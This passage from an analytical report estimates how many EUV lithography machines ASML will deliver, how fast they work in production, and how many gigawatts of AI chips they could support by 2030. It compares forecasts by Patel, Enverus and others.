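| NXE:4200G | Low-NA | Over 280 | 2029 |
| Machine with 1,000-watt light source | Low-NA | 330 | 2031 |
| EXE:5000 | High-NA | 110 | In use |
| EXE:5200B | High-NA | 175 | In use |
| EXE:5200C | High-NA | Over 185 | 2027 |
| EXE:5400D | High-NA | Over 195 | 2029 |

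Tom's Hardware calculates that a 3800F can make 21,600 more exposures a month than a 3800E. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, one machine can finish 1,080 more wafers a month without any extra clean-room space. The calculation assumes that the machine never stops, so the real gain will be smaller.

These speeds would raise the wafer capacity delivered in the scenario where ASML's output stays at 110 machines a year from 2028. The last row converts each year's deliveries into the number of 3800Es with the same specified capacity, assuming that all machines delivered in 2028 and 2029 are 3800Fs and all those delivered in 2030 are the 280-wafer model.

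| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-NA machines delivered | 65 | 85 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 480 |
| Specified wafers per hour | 230 | 230 | 260 | 260 | 280 | |
| Equivalent number of 3800Es | 65 | 85 | 124 | 124 | 134 | 532 |

Faster models add 11% to the five-year total, as much as 52 extra machines would. But if Wennink's factor of 1.7 between 2020 and 2025 machines is right, a machine from 2020 counts as only about 0.6 of a current one, unless its owner has upgraded it.

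### Light, dose and the speed of real production

A resist needs a certain amount of light energy per square centimetre, called the dose, before it will form the pattern properly. The time a machine spends on each wafer is roughly

seconds per wafer = handling time + dose × exposed area / light power at the wafer

Brighter light shortens exposure time but not handling time, which covers loading and aligning the wafer and moving from one field to the next. Throughput therefore rises less than power does. ASML expects a 67% increase in power, from 600 to 1,000 watts, to raise throughput by 50%, from 220 to 330 wafers an hour.

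We can use these two points to estimate how dose affects throughput. At 220 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 16.4 seconds. If only power differed between the two points, exposure would account for 13.6 of those seconds and handling for 2.7. Doubling the dose would then raise the total to 30 seconds and cut throughput to 120 wafers an hour. This probably exaggerates the effect, because the 1,000-watt machine will also have faster stages and better optics. But it shows how a working machine can run well below its specified speed. Finer patterns often need a higher dose, because their edges come out randomly rough when too few photons hit the wafer.

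Machines also lose production time when they stop for maintenance, expose test wafers, or wait for masks or wafers. Other factory equipment may be too slow to keep them supplied. Patel assumes that an EUV machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and is available 90% of the time. That averages 67.5 wafers an hour over the year, or 29% of the 3800E's specified speed. He doesn't explain where the 75 comes from, and says he is ignoring improvements in throughput for simplicity.

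Patel's average is plausible for a mixture of old and new machines but looks low for new ones. Even at double the dose and 90% availability, the rough estimate above is 108 wafers an hour. A 3800E would have to lose more than another third of its output to waiting and test wafers to fall to Patel's average. This uncertainty about output per machine affects estimates of how many gigawatts of AI chips the installed machines can support, and its effect is larger than that of ASML making ten or twenty more or fewer machines a year.

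### When the 1,000-watt source will arrive

The new light source will use about 100,000 tin droplets a second instead of 60,000, and three laser pulses per droplet instead of two. According to Tom's Hardware, the first pulse flattens the droplet, the second thins it, and the third turns it into the plasma that gives off EUV light.

ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source in February 2026 but had not yet built all of the technology into a product. Michael Purvis, who leads ASML's work on EUV light sources, said the source could sustain that power under the conditions customers require, according to Evertiq (2026). Van Gerven (2026) more cautiously calls it a proof of concept. This fits better with an ASML spokesperson's statement to Tom's Hardware that the new droplet generator was still in development and years from commercial use. More droplets also produce more debris, which the machine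 must remove before it reaches the mask. To use the extra light, ASML needs new optics and faster stages, and other companies have to develop suitable resists and pellicles, the thin films that protect masks from dust.

The published dates differ by about a year. Teun van Gogh, who runs ASML's low-NA business, said in February that customers could process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030. heise online's *EUV Lithography* also reports that the technology should be ready for mass production by then. Two months later Fouquet said that low-NA machines would run at that speed in 2031. These dates most likely mean that ASML expects to finish the technology around 2030 and that chipmakers will use it in production from 2031, so a forecast for 2030 should leave it out.

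The choice of year makes little difference to that forecast. If half of the 110 machines delivered in 2030 ran at 330 wafers an hour instead of 280, the extra speed would add about as much output as five more machines, because the new machines would work for only half the year on average. That is less than 1% of the output of the 700 or so machines in place.

After 2030 the effect could be much larger. Purvis sees a fairly clear path to 1,500 watts and no fundamental obstacle to 2,000. Van Gerven puts the eventual throughput at 400 to 500 wafers an hour, about twice that of a 3800E. It's less clear how much existing machines would benefit. In Jacobs's *ASML pushes EUV power to 1,000 watts*, Purvis describes the advance as compatible with ASML's existing hardware architecture, but an old machine with a brighter source would still have slower stages and less efficient optics.

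### Upgrades to machines already installed

Chipmakers can get more capacity sooner by upgrading the machines they own. ASML said in July that many of its upgrades were mostly software, took little machine time and raised productivity immediately. According to Statementdog's summary of the July investor call, ASML has upgrades for all its EUV and DUV immersion models and is developing more. Upgrades need no extra clean-room space, which makes them especially useful in 2026 and 2027. Patel said that memory makers had nowhere to put new machines and wouldn't have significant new factories until late 2027 or 2028.

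Demand has been stronger than ASML expected. Its revenue from service and upgrades was €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, €2.8 billion in the second and €3.3 billion in the third, and it forecast €3.7 billion for the fourth. That would bring the year's total to €12.3 billion, 50% more than the €8.2 billion of 2025, whereas in July ASML had expected growth of just over 30%. It attributed most of the unexpected revenue in the second and third quarters to upgrades, but it doesn't report upgrade revenue separately from service revenue, so we can't tell how many machines its customers upgraded.

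ASML also hasn't published an average gain in throughput. The 3800E's increase from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, or 4.5%, gives some idea of the size. ASML will have delivered roughly 100 of these machines by the end of 2026, so the same gain on all of them would equal four or five new ones. A gain of 5% across 300 machines of all ages would equal 15 new machines, almost a quarter of ASML's low-NA output in 2026. Upgrades can add significant capacity for a year or two, but they can't replace growth in deliveries for long, because each machine's optics and stages limit how much faster it can run.

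### High-NA machines

A High-NA machine exposes fewer wafers an hour than a low-NA one. The table compares the High-NA EXE:5200B, at 175 wafers an hour, with the low-NA NXE:3800E, at 230. High-NA therefore adds capacity only on layers that a low-NA machine can't print in a single exposure. Fouquet said in April that ASML's customers had reported using High-NA to replace three masks with one, and about 100 process steps with 10.

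| Low-NA exposures the layer needs | Layers per hour, low-NA | Layers per hour, High-NA | Low-NA machines that one High-NA machine replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 175 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 115 | 175 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 77 | 175 | 2.3 |

A High-NA machine costs about 1.5 times as much as a low-NA one. On machine cost alone, it roughly breaks even when one High-NA exposure replaces two low-NA exposures, and it is clearly cheaper when one replaces three. Chipmakers also avoid the etching and other steps that each extra exposure requires.

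This helps explain TSMC's reluctance. On the July call, a UBS analyst said that TSMC had called High-NA too expensive, and suggested that it might be able to expose a layer three times on low-NA machines at a competitive cost. ASML answered that High-NA would become cheaper than multiple exposures once the machines were as mature as its low-NA ones. There is some evidence that they are maturing. Tom's Hardware reports that High-NA machines are now available nearly 90% of the time, the same figure Patel assumes for EUV machines in general. But low-NA machines are improving too. Today's High-NA machine replaces only 1.3 low-NA 3800F machines on a layer that needs two low-NA exposures.

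Intel is furthest ahead in adopting High-NA machines. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July that Intel was using High-NA to print certain layers of some Panther Lake processors, with the same yield as on low-NA machines. Intel has qualified both kinds of machine for those layers, so it can move work to High-NA when its low-NA machines are busy. It plans to use High-NA in its next generation, 14A, in 2028. Samsung plans to start with DRAM in 2028 and logic later, and TSMC plans to start in 2030 or 2031.

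High-NA machines have exposed few wafers so far. Malik puts the total at 500,000 in December 2025, and Killian (2026), in *Intel Foundry And ASML Pass 1 Million Wafers On High-NA EUV Lithography*, puts it at a million in September 2026. If both figures count the same machines, they exposed about 500,000 wafers between them in nine months. At Patel's production rate, a single low-NA machine would expose about 440,000 in that time.

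High-NA machines could matter for memory and for Intel by 2030. Bank of America expected ASML to sell 15 in 2028. If ASML sells that many each year from 2028 through 2030, chipmakers will have received about 55 more by the end of 2030. Those could do the work of roughly 80 to 125 low-NA machines if they spent all their time on layers that would otherwise need two or three exposures. Their actual contribution will be much smaller, because some will go to research, many will have arrived recently, and chipmakers must first design their processes around them. TSMC, which makes most AI processors, will only just be starting to adopt them.

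Larger masks for High-NA machines would also raise productivity, but ASML is targeting 2033, too late to affect output in 2030. With today's masks, High-NA optics can print only half the usual area in one exposure, so large chips need two exposures joined together. TSMC has asked ASML to help it lead a consortium to introduce masks twice as wide. TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026) puts the expected productivity gain at 40%.

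### More EUV passes per wafer

The number of EUV passes per wafer is rising in both logic and memory. Patel says a 3-nanometre logic wafer has about 70 lithography layers, of which 20 use EUV, and ASML expects A14 and A10 to need more. ASML (2026) says DRAM makers are increasingly replacing several DUV exposures with one EUV exposure because it costs less. Sterling reports that JPMorgan's analysts also noted rising EUV use per chip.

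Neither ASML nor Patel gives pass counts for the coming generations, so we can only calculate the effect of a hypothetical increase. Moving from the 3800E to the 280-wafer model raises specified throughput by 22%. If a logic wafer needed 24 passes instead of 20, the extra passes would cancel nearly all of that gain.

An extra pass has a bigger effect in DRAM because DRAM wafers need fewer passes. Patel's figures for Nvidia's Rubin chips imply about five EUV passes per DRAM wafer. One more would increase the EUV time per wafer by 20%, compared with 5% for a logic wafer.

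Newer generations need more EUV passes per wafer, but they usually also fit more transistors or memory on each wafer, so the same amount of EUV time may still produce more computing power. In DRAM, each new EUV pass also frees DUV immersion machines and other equipment. In a forecast of the number of wafers, however, the extra passes offset at least some of the gain from ASML's faster machines.

### Older processes and DUV multiple patterning

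Chipmakers can make 7-nanometre chips using only DUV machines. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's interviewer, asked whether TSMC's older factories could make AI chips if EUV machines ran short. He compared Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip that performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with the later B100, which performs a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain came from better design, which engineers could reuse in a new 7-nanometre chip.

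Dylan Patel replied that this comparison understates the gap. Nvidia designed its newer chips for shorter number formats, so their performance in 16-bit arithmetic is no longer the right measure. Large AI models also run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between nearby chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. An older process fits less computing power on each chip, so a model needs more chips and loses more time moving data between them.

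As evidence he cited two open models, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5. When generating 100 tokens (pieces of text) a second, they run about 20 times better on Nvidia's Blackwell chips than on the earlier Hopper ones, although Blackwell's raw computing speed is only two or three times higher. But as he acknowledged, Nvidia makes both chips on the same process generation, so the example shows how much networking and design matter, and some of those improvements would also work at 7 nanometres. Huawei already combines two 7-nanometre chips in one package. Patel objected that any packaging improvement at 7 nanometres would probably also work at 3, so the 7-nanometre chips would stay behind.

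Patel accepted that AI companies might use 7-nanometre chips if computing power became scarce enough to justify the higher cost and electricity use. The factories to make them already exist, so this is the substitute most likely to matter by 2030. But it solves only part of the problem, because 7-nanometre processors also need memory. On Patel's figures, just over half of the EUV passes for Rubin chips are for 3-nanometre wafers, and most of the rest are for DRAM.

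Chipmakers could also keep their current processes and move some layers from EUV back to DUV multiple patterning. ASML will sell an immersion machine in 2027 that exposes 330 wafers an hour. If a layer needs three immersion exposures instead of one EUV exposure, that machine finishes 110 layers an hour, compared with 260 for a 3800F. Replacing ten 3800Fs would take about 24 immersion machines, nearly a fifth of ASML's immersion output in 2026. The switch would also require more etching equipment and clean-room space, which chipmakers want for other things.

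Printing some layers with DUV instead of EUV could reduce demand for EUV machines somewhat before 2030, though it may not be possible for the finest layers. DRAM makers could delay the switch to EUV on some layers, since they already know how to print them with DUV. They would lose some of the cost savings that made EUV attractive, but they could probably afford that while memory prices are high.

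### Chinese EUV machines and other light sources

China can't buy EUV machines, so its chipmakers use ASML's DUV machines for their 7-nanometre chips. Patel expects Chinese companies to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many of them. He compares these companies with ASML, which had EUV working in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production. If China took as long from 2030, it would reach mass production between 2035 and 2037.

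China could move faster, because it knows that the technology works and is spending heavily on it. But even if a Chinese EUV machine printed good wafers in 2028, China would have only two years to build a supply chain and raise output, so Chinese EUV is unlikely to add much to the world's supply by 2030. Chinese DUV machines could matter sooner. They would let China make more 7-nanometre chips even if export controls cut off ASML's machines. Patel was sure that China would make its own DUV machines by 2030, and guessed at about 100 a year, though he called the number "a shot in the dark".

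In the United States, xLight is developing a free-electron laser, which produces light by sending accelerated electrons through magnets. In late 2025 the US government announced a possible investment of up to $150 million in the company. Another start-up, Substrate, is developing its own lithography machine. Elon Musk also favours free-electron lasers, but Sterling reports that ASML sees no reason to try them, given the progress of its own lasers. Shilov (2026), in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, also reports that ASML is staying with its 1,000-watt plasma source.

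ASML has an interest in defending a technology it has spent decades developing, but its position makes sense for this decade. ASML already expects more light from its own source than it can use before about 2031. A free-electron laser would replace only one part of the machine, so ASML would still have to assemble the stages and optics. Substrate would avoid ASML, but it would have to take a new kind of machine from development to mass production in about four years, faster than ASML did with EUV.

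## From machines to gigawatts of AI chips

In March 2026 Patel estimated that the EUV machines in place by 2030 could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. A gigawatt of AI chips means enough chips, including their memory, to fill a data centre that draws one gigawatt of power. Less than three months later the energy data company Enverus put the world's production in 2030 at 25 gigawatts, with a range of 18 to 35, according to *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026).

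Much of this eightfold gap comes from different assumptions about AI's share of the machines. Patel's figure assumes that every machine makes AI chips, which he says is not the case. Enverus expects AI to use about 30% of all EUV passes in 2030. Applying that share to Patel's 200 gigawatts gives 60 gigawatts, which is still 2.4 times Enverus's figure.

### Patel's calculation

Patel counts the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin, the AI chip generation Nvidia was due to release in late 2026. He gives a total of about 2 million EUV passes and a figure of 20 passes per 3-nanometre wafer, but no separate figures for the 5-nanometre and DRAM wafers. SemiWiki's report on a 2022 ASML presentation can fill the gap. It gives ten or more EUV layers for 5-nanometre logic, about 20 for 3-nanometre logic and about five for DRAM. The table uses 12 for the 5-nanometre wafers.

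| Kind of wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | EUV passes per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1,100,000 |
| 5-nanometre logic | 6,000 | 12 | 72,000 |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 5 | 850,000 |
| Total | 231,000 | | 2,022,000 |

The total matches his. He assumes that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour with 90% uptime, which comes to about 591,000 passes a year. A gigawatt therefore takes about 3.38 machines working for a full year. He rounds this to 3.5, and 700 machines divided by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts. Without the rounding, the result would be 207 gigawatts.

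In general form:

gigawatts per year = machines × wafers per hour × uptime × 8,760 × AI's share / EUV passes per gigawatt

The formula only multiplies and divides, so an error of a factor of two in any input changes the answer by the same factor. Throughput has the widest range of plausible values. At the NXE:3800E's specified 230 wafers an hour, one machine makes 1.8 million passes a year. A gigawatt of chips then needs only 1.1 machines, and 700 machines could make about 635 gigawatts of chips.

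### How many wafers a machine exposes in production

ASML's specified speeds apply under favourable conditions. Bits&Chips reports that they are based on a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and many layers need more. Some machines also ran below their specified speed at first. ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025) mentions many field upgrades to bring NXE:3800E machines up to 220 wafers an hour.

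The best evidence on real production comes from ASML's slides. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) gives the total number of wafers that all low-NA production machines had exposed, and the number of machines shipped. Dividing the yearly increase in wafers by the number of machines gives the average machine's output for that year.

| Period | Wafers exposed | Average number of low-NA machines shipped to date | Wafers per machine per hour, day and night |
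|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16 million | 69 | 26 |
| 2021 | 33 million | 106 | 36 |
| 2022 | 52 million | 154 | 39 |
| First quarter of 2023 | 13 million | 186 | 32 |

Patel's assumptions imply an average of 67.5 per hour over the whole year, well above any of these figures. The fall in early 2023 probably happened because factories had less work during the chip downturn.

Chen (2023), in *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, got nearly the same result for late 2022, 904 wafers a day per machine. ASML must be counting every pass a wafer makes through a machine, as Patel's formula requires. If it counted each wafer only once, a possibility Chen considered, a machine running at 120 wafers an hour would appear to process only eight an hour when each wafer needed 15 passes. Chen's other explanations for the low figure are idle machines, research wafers and doses far above 30 millijoules. ASML's totals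 don't show how much each contributes.

Some of the machines in the table had been shipped but weren't yet working. If installation takes five months, about 130 machines were in use on average in 2022, and they exposed an average of 46 wafers an hour each. Maas and colleagues count 51 machines that each exposed over half a million wafers that year, or at least 57 an hour. The record for a full week was more than 2,900 wafers a day, or about 121 an hour, on a model that ASML specified at 160 an hour.

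Two other estimates are lower than Patel's. SemiAnalysis, Patel's own firm, once wrote that ten EUV machines could support only about 15,000 3-nanometre wafers a month. At 20 passes per wafer, that is 41 passes an hour per machine. In *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, Chen (2026) starts from a regulatory filing in which SK Hynix reported an order for EUV machines worth about $8 billion, enough for roughly 40. He assumes that the company needs 20 of them to make another 100,000 DRAM wafers a month with five EUV layers each, which gives 34 passes an hour per machine. But he had to guess how many machines were for that expansion. If SK Hynix needed only ten, the result would be 68.

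Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* assumes that each machine processes far more, 200 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year. At that rate, the 280 machines it counts would make 392 million passes a year, 7.5 times the number in 2022. That looks much too high, because there would be fewer than twice as many machines.

Patel's uptime of 90% is reasonable. ASML's average in 2019 was around 75%, or 85% for customers who put off updates, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*. Chipmakers require 90% for volume production with High-NA machines, according to *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026). But an available machine may still be waiting for wafers.

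We can estimate throughput in 2030 from the share of their specified speed that machines achieved in 2022. The middle of the three models then in use was specified at 135 wafers an hour, so working machines achieved about 34% of their specification. Suppose today's low-NA machines have an average specified speed of 160 wafers an hour, and ASML's output levels off at 110 machines a year from 2028. With the faster models ASML plans to deliver, the average specified speed of low-NA machines in use in 2030 would be about 210 wafers an hour. At 34% of that, each would expose about 71 wafers an hour.

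So Patel's 67.5 is defensible for 2030, though it would have been far too high for 2022. It is already high enough to include the throughput improvements he meant to ignore. The average could be as low as 46 if higher doses cancelled out the gains from faster machines, or about 108, roughly half the specified speed, if scarcity led chipmakers to keep their machines busier. Such a gain has some precedent, since TSMC doubled its daily wafers per EUV machine between 2019 and 2023, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*.

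| Assumption | Wafers per hour over the whole year | EUV machines per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 average, working machines | 46 | 5.0 |
| Patel | 67.5 | 3.4 |
| About half the specified speed in 2030 | 108 | 2.1 |
| Live in the Future | 160 | 1.4 |
| NXE:3800E at full speed, 90% uptime | 207 | 1.1 |

### How many passes a gigawatt needs

Patel doesn't explain how he arrived at 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, but we can check the figure against the number of chips in a one-gigawatt data centre. Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, expects a data centre of that size to hold up to 3,557 Rubin racks, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Each rack has 72 processor packages with two large dies (pieces of silicon) each, so the data centre would hold up to about 512,000 dies.

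The brokerage Bernstein estimates that such a die measures about 825 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's TeraFab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims*. About 62 whole dies of that size fit on a wafer. If 60% of them work, or about 37 per wafer, making the processors takes about 14,000 wafers. Live in the Future gives a lower figure of 30 good dies per wafer for the previous generation, which would raise the total to 17,000 wafers.

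Besides these processors, Nvidia uses 3-nanometre wafers for the racks' central processors, several kinds of network switch and the signal-processing chips in optical links, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. Bernstein estimates that making a terawatt of chips a year would take 22.4 million wafers for AI processors and 2.7 million for central processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*. Together, that is about 25,000 wafers per gigawatt, less than half of Patel's number.

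Low yield is unlikely to account for the whole difference. If all 55,000 wafers were for the main processors, each wafer would supply only nine good dies out of 62. Different assumptions about the power per rack are a better explanation. Foxconn's number implies 281 kilowatts per rack, including cooling and other equipment, whereas Bernstein assumed 120 kilowatts for a Rubin rack. At 120 kilowatts, a gigawatt would power 8,333 racks, whose main processors would need 32,000 to 40,000 wafers. Adding the other chips could bring the total close to Patel's 55,000. But if Foxconn is right about the number of racks, 55,000 is probably too high.

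Bernstein's estimate for memory is either wrong or counts something else. It is about 16,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory per gigawatt, compared with Patel's 170,000 for all DRAM. A Rubin package has eight memory stacks, so the racks in Foxconn's data centre contain about 2 million stacks. Each wafer would have to supply 130 of them. With 12 DRAM dies in a stack, that is more than 1,500 dies per wafer. Each die would have about 45 square millimetres, less than half the area of a real one.

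Patel's number for memory looks more realistic. If a wafer yields 300 usable high-bandwidth memory dies, the stacks need about 82,000 wafers. The central processors also use large amounts of ordinary DRAM, which could plausibly account for most of the rest.

Patel's implied five EUV passes per DRAM wafer fits current production. Chen reports that SK Hynix used four EUV layers in one recent generation and planned five for the next. But the number will probably be higher by 2030. *ASML Investor Day takeaways* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that at its 2024 investor meeting, ASML expected DRAM to go from five EUV exposures in 2025 to between seven and ten in 2030, or fewer if memory makers adopt High-NA. The table shows the effect of more exposures at Patel's throughput.

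| Logic wafers at 3 nanometres | EUV passes per DRAM wafer | EUV passes per gigawatt | EUV machines per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (Bernstein) | 5 | 1.4 million | 2.4 |
| 55,000 (Patel) | 5 | 2.0 million | 3.4 |
| 25,000 (Bernstein) | 10 | 2.3 million | 3.8 |
| 55,000 (Patel) | 7 | 2.4 million | 4.0 |
| 55,000 (Patel) | 10 | 2.9 million | 4.9 |

If Patel has too many logic wafers and too few passes for memory, the two errors roughly cancel out, so his total of 2 million is a reasonable middle value. Newer DRAM also stores more data per wafer, which would reduce the number of wafers needed and offset some of the extra passes.

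More efficient chips do more computing per gigawatt, but efficiency doesn't by itself change how many wafers are needed for a gigawatt of chips. That depends on how much power each wafer's chips draw. If new designs draw 50% more power for the same area of silicon, the same machines will make 50% more gigawatts of chips, even if those chips do hardly any more computing. Two forecasts in gigawatts can therefore differ even if they expect the same number of chips.

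### From shipment to finished chips

A new EUV machine takes four to six months to install and qualify for production, according to Live in the Future, an unsigned analysis. ASML's first High-NA machine took longer, but its design was new. It shipped in the last quarter of 2023 and exposed its first wafer in the third quarter of 2024, according to Malik.

Making the chips also takes time. If a wafer spends six months in the factory and its EUV passes are spread evenly over that period, the average pass takes place three months before the wafer is finished. Installing the machine takes five months, so chips come about eight months after the machine ships. Packaging the chips and installing them in a data centre adds further time.

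A low-NA machine that ASML ships on 1 January 2030 would start production around the beginning of June. A wafer that enters the factory then would be finished around the beginning of December. Some chips would come out sooner, because wafers that are already partly finished can use the machine for their later layers. If ASML ships 110 low-NA machines evenly over 2030, they contribute only as much to that year's chips as six machines working all year.

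The next table applies the eight-month delay to the three scenarios for ASML's output. It uses Patel's figures for throughput and passes per gigawatt (2 million), and counts only low-NA machines.

| Scenario | Average in place during 2030 | Machines contributing to 2030's chips | Gigawatts if all serve AI | Gigawatts at a 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 110 | 675–725 | 602–652 | 178–193 | 53–58 |
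| Flat at 122 | 705–755 | 624–674 | 184–199 | 55–60 |
| 30% growth continues | 746–796 | 632–682 | 187–202 | 56–60 |

The delay lowers the result by about 10% in the first scenario and 15% in the third. This makes the scenarios even more alike, since chipmakers would finish only about 5% more AI chips in 2030 in the third than in the first.

With shipments of 110 a year, cutting installation time by one month would put about nine more machines to work, an increase of only 1.5%.

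### AI's share of EUV passes

Enverus estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of the world's EUV passes in 2025. It expects that share to grow more from chipmakers adding machines than from their moving existing ones to AI. The reason, according to Kearl's *Scarcity of the EUV Lithography Machine, Infinite Demand*, is that existing machines are already committed to phones, cars and consumer electronics.

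Patel agrees that there is little left to move, but he thinks that is because chipmakers have already moved so much. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, and his interviewer cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia alone will have around 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in 2027. AI's share of all EUV passes will be much lower, because the machines also print 2-nanometre phone chips, older generations of logic and ordinary DRAM. Still, assuming that AI will account for only 30% of passes in 2030 seems cautious.

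If AI used 22.5% of the 275 low-NA machines at the end of 2025, it had the equivalent of 62. In the scenario with flat output of 110 a year, chipmakers have about 627 low-NA machines contributing to chips in 2030, of which 352 are new. A 30% share would be 188 machines, so AI would need another 126, or only 36% of the new ones. If it got half of the new machines, its share of the total would be 38%, and if it got three quarters, 52%.

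AI's share of new machines in 2030 seems more likely to be 30% to 50% than below 30%, because AI companies have been willing to pay more and Patel says TSMC earns higher margins on high-performance computing chips than on mobile chips. A lower share is possible because makers of phone and server chips are also moving to processes with more EUV layers, so they need additional machines to produce the same number of wafers. A better estimate would start from actual chip production. Epoch AI does this for logic wafers and memory, using each chip's specifications and assumed yields, and then compares AI's use with total supply.

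The next table shows how strongly throughput and AI's share affect the gigawatt estimate. It assumes 627 productive low-NA machines and 2 million passes per gigawatt.

| Wafers per hour over the whole year | AI's share 20% | AI's share 30% | AI's share 50% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 25 GW | 38 GW | 63 GW | 126 GW |
| 67.5 | 37 GW | 56 GW | 93 GW | 185 GW |
| 108 | 59 GW | 89 GW | 148 GW | 297 GW |
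| 207 | 114 GW | 171 GW | 284 GW | 568 GW |

The last row is a theoretical limit, reached only if every machine runs at full speed whenever it is available. The other three rows still range from 38 to 148 gigawatts at shares of 30% to 50%.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year. Patel calls this reasonable because it is only about a quarter of 200 gigawatts. But if AI's share leaves 56 gigawatts for all AI companies together, OpenAI would need more than 90% of that.

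### Why Enverus arrives at 25 gigawatts

Only subscribers can read Enverus's full report, so we can't see the throughput or the number of passes per gigawatt it assumes. But we can bring Patel's figure close to Enverus's by changing his inputs within the ranges above.

| Change, added to those above it | Gigawatts in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Patel's 700 machines, all serving AI | 200 |
| AI gets 30% of EUV passes | 60 |
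| 627 productive low-NA machines instead of 700 | 54 |
| 46 wafers an hour instead of 67.5 | 37 |
| 10 EUV passes per DRAM wafer instead of 5 | 26 |

The last two changes are at the pessimistic end of their ranges. Enverus may have used quite different assumptions, such as fewer machines, since it published its report before ASML raised its plans in July.

Enverus may also count gigawatts differently. Its press release gives "AI chip production" in gigawatts, which could mean the power of the processors alone, whereas Patel counts the power of the whole data centre. If processors drew half of a data centre's power, 25 gigawatts of processors would correspond to 50 gigawatts of data centres. That would explain most of the difference between 25 and 60 gigawatts, even if Enverus and Patel agreed about EUV machines.

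If Enverus does mean whole data centres, its forecast looks low compared with current production. Patel says companies are adding about 20 gigawatts of capacity in the United States alone in 2026. When Elon Musk announced Terafab, he said the chip industry makes about 2% of what his companies will need, according to fernandovd's *Terafab*. His goal is a terawatt a year, so that is also about 20 gigawatts, but worldwide. Patel and Musk both gave round numbers and didn't show their calculations.

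Starting from 20 gigawatts in 2026 also avoids having to estimate how many wafers each machine exposes, because only the change since then matters. If output levels off at 110 machines a year, then with the eight-month delay about 270 low-NA machines contribute to the chips finished in 2026 and about 627, or 2.3 times as many, to those finished in 2030. If AI's share also rises from 22.5% to 30%, production grows to about 62 gigawatts.

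Most AI chips made in 2026 are from the generation before Rubin, and their logic wafers need roughly 12 EUV passes rather than Rubin's 20. Using 20 passes for logic would lower the result to about 49 gigawatts, and also using ten for DRAM would lower it to 34. But the machines of 2030 should be about 30% faster on average, which would raise this range to 44 to 63 gigawatts, close to Patel's figure at a 30% share and above Enverus's whole range.

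Under the same definition, Enverus's base case would be right only if AI chip production grew slowly, by about 6% a year from 2026 to 2030, while the number of low-NA machines in use more than doubled.

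## When machine supply would limit AI compute

The supply of EUV machines limits AI compute only if companies want more AI chips than the machines can print and no other input runs out first. How soon that happens depends more on how fast demand grows than on the exact number of machines.

### How a ceiling works in a projection

A projection of AI compute with supply limits takes the smallest of several numbers:

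AI chips made = smallest of (chips demanded, chips the EUV machines can print, chips with enough memory, chips that factories can package, chips that data centres can power)

Production grows as fast as demand until demand exceeds what the scarcest input can support. After that, production grows only as fast as the supply of that input. If suppliers expand that supply quickly, the next scarcest input becomes the limit.

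For example, suppose AI starts with 20% of the world's EUV capacity, demand for AI computing power triples every year, and EUV capacity grows 20% a year. The table shows the share of capacity that AI would need, first with unchanged chips and then with chips whose computing power per EUV pass grows 35% a year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power demanded | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
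| World EUV capacity | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 |
| Share AI needs, same chips | 20% | 50% | 125% | 313% |
| Share AI needs, better chips | 20% | 37% | 69% | 127% |

If AI's share of capacity couldn't rise above 20%, machine supply would limit AI compute from the first day. A rising share would postpone the limit by 21 months, and better chips would postpone it by another ten months. After that, AI compute could grow by only 62% a year instead of 200%. If phones and other products kept half the capacity, the limit would arrive after about a year and a half, even with better chips.

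Doubling EUV capacity at the start would delay the limit by only about 13 months, because demand would soon catch up. The twofold uncertainty about how many wafers a machine exposes therefore affects the date less than the number of gigawatts. The date depends much more on demand growth. If demand only doubled each year, AI wouldn't reach the limit for more than seven years.

The 20% growth rate is close to what ASML's plans imply. If output levels off at 110 low-NA machines a year, the number of machines contributing to finished chips would grow by 23% a year from 2026 to 2030. By the end of 2030, the installed base would be growing by only 17% a year. Faster machines would add roughly 7% a year to capacity.

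The 35% gain from better chips is probably too high, because it measures computing power per area of silicon, not per EUV pass. The figure comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about rapid AI progress. Dean expects the move to 3-nanometre chips to improve performance 1.7-fold, but those wafers need about 20 EUV passes instead of roughly 12. The move therefore adds almost no computing power per pass, and the gain that remains comes mainly from better chip design.

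### Packaging and power

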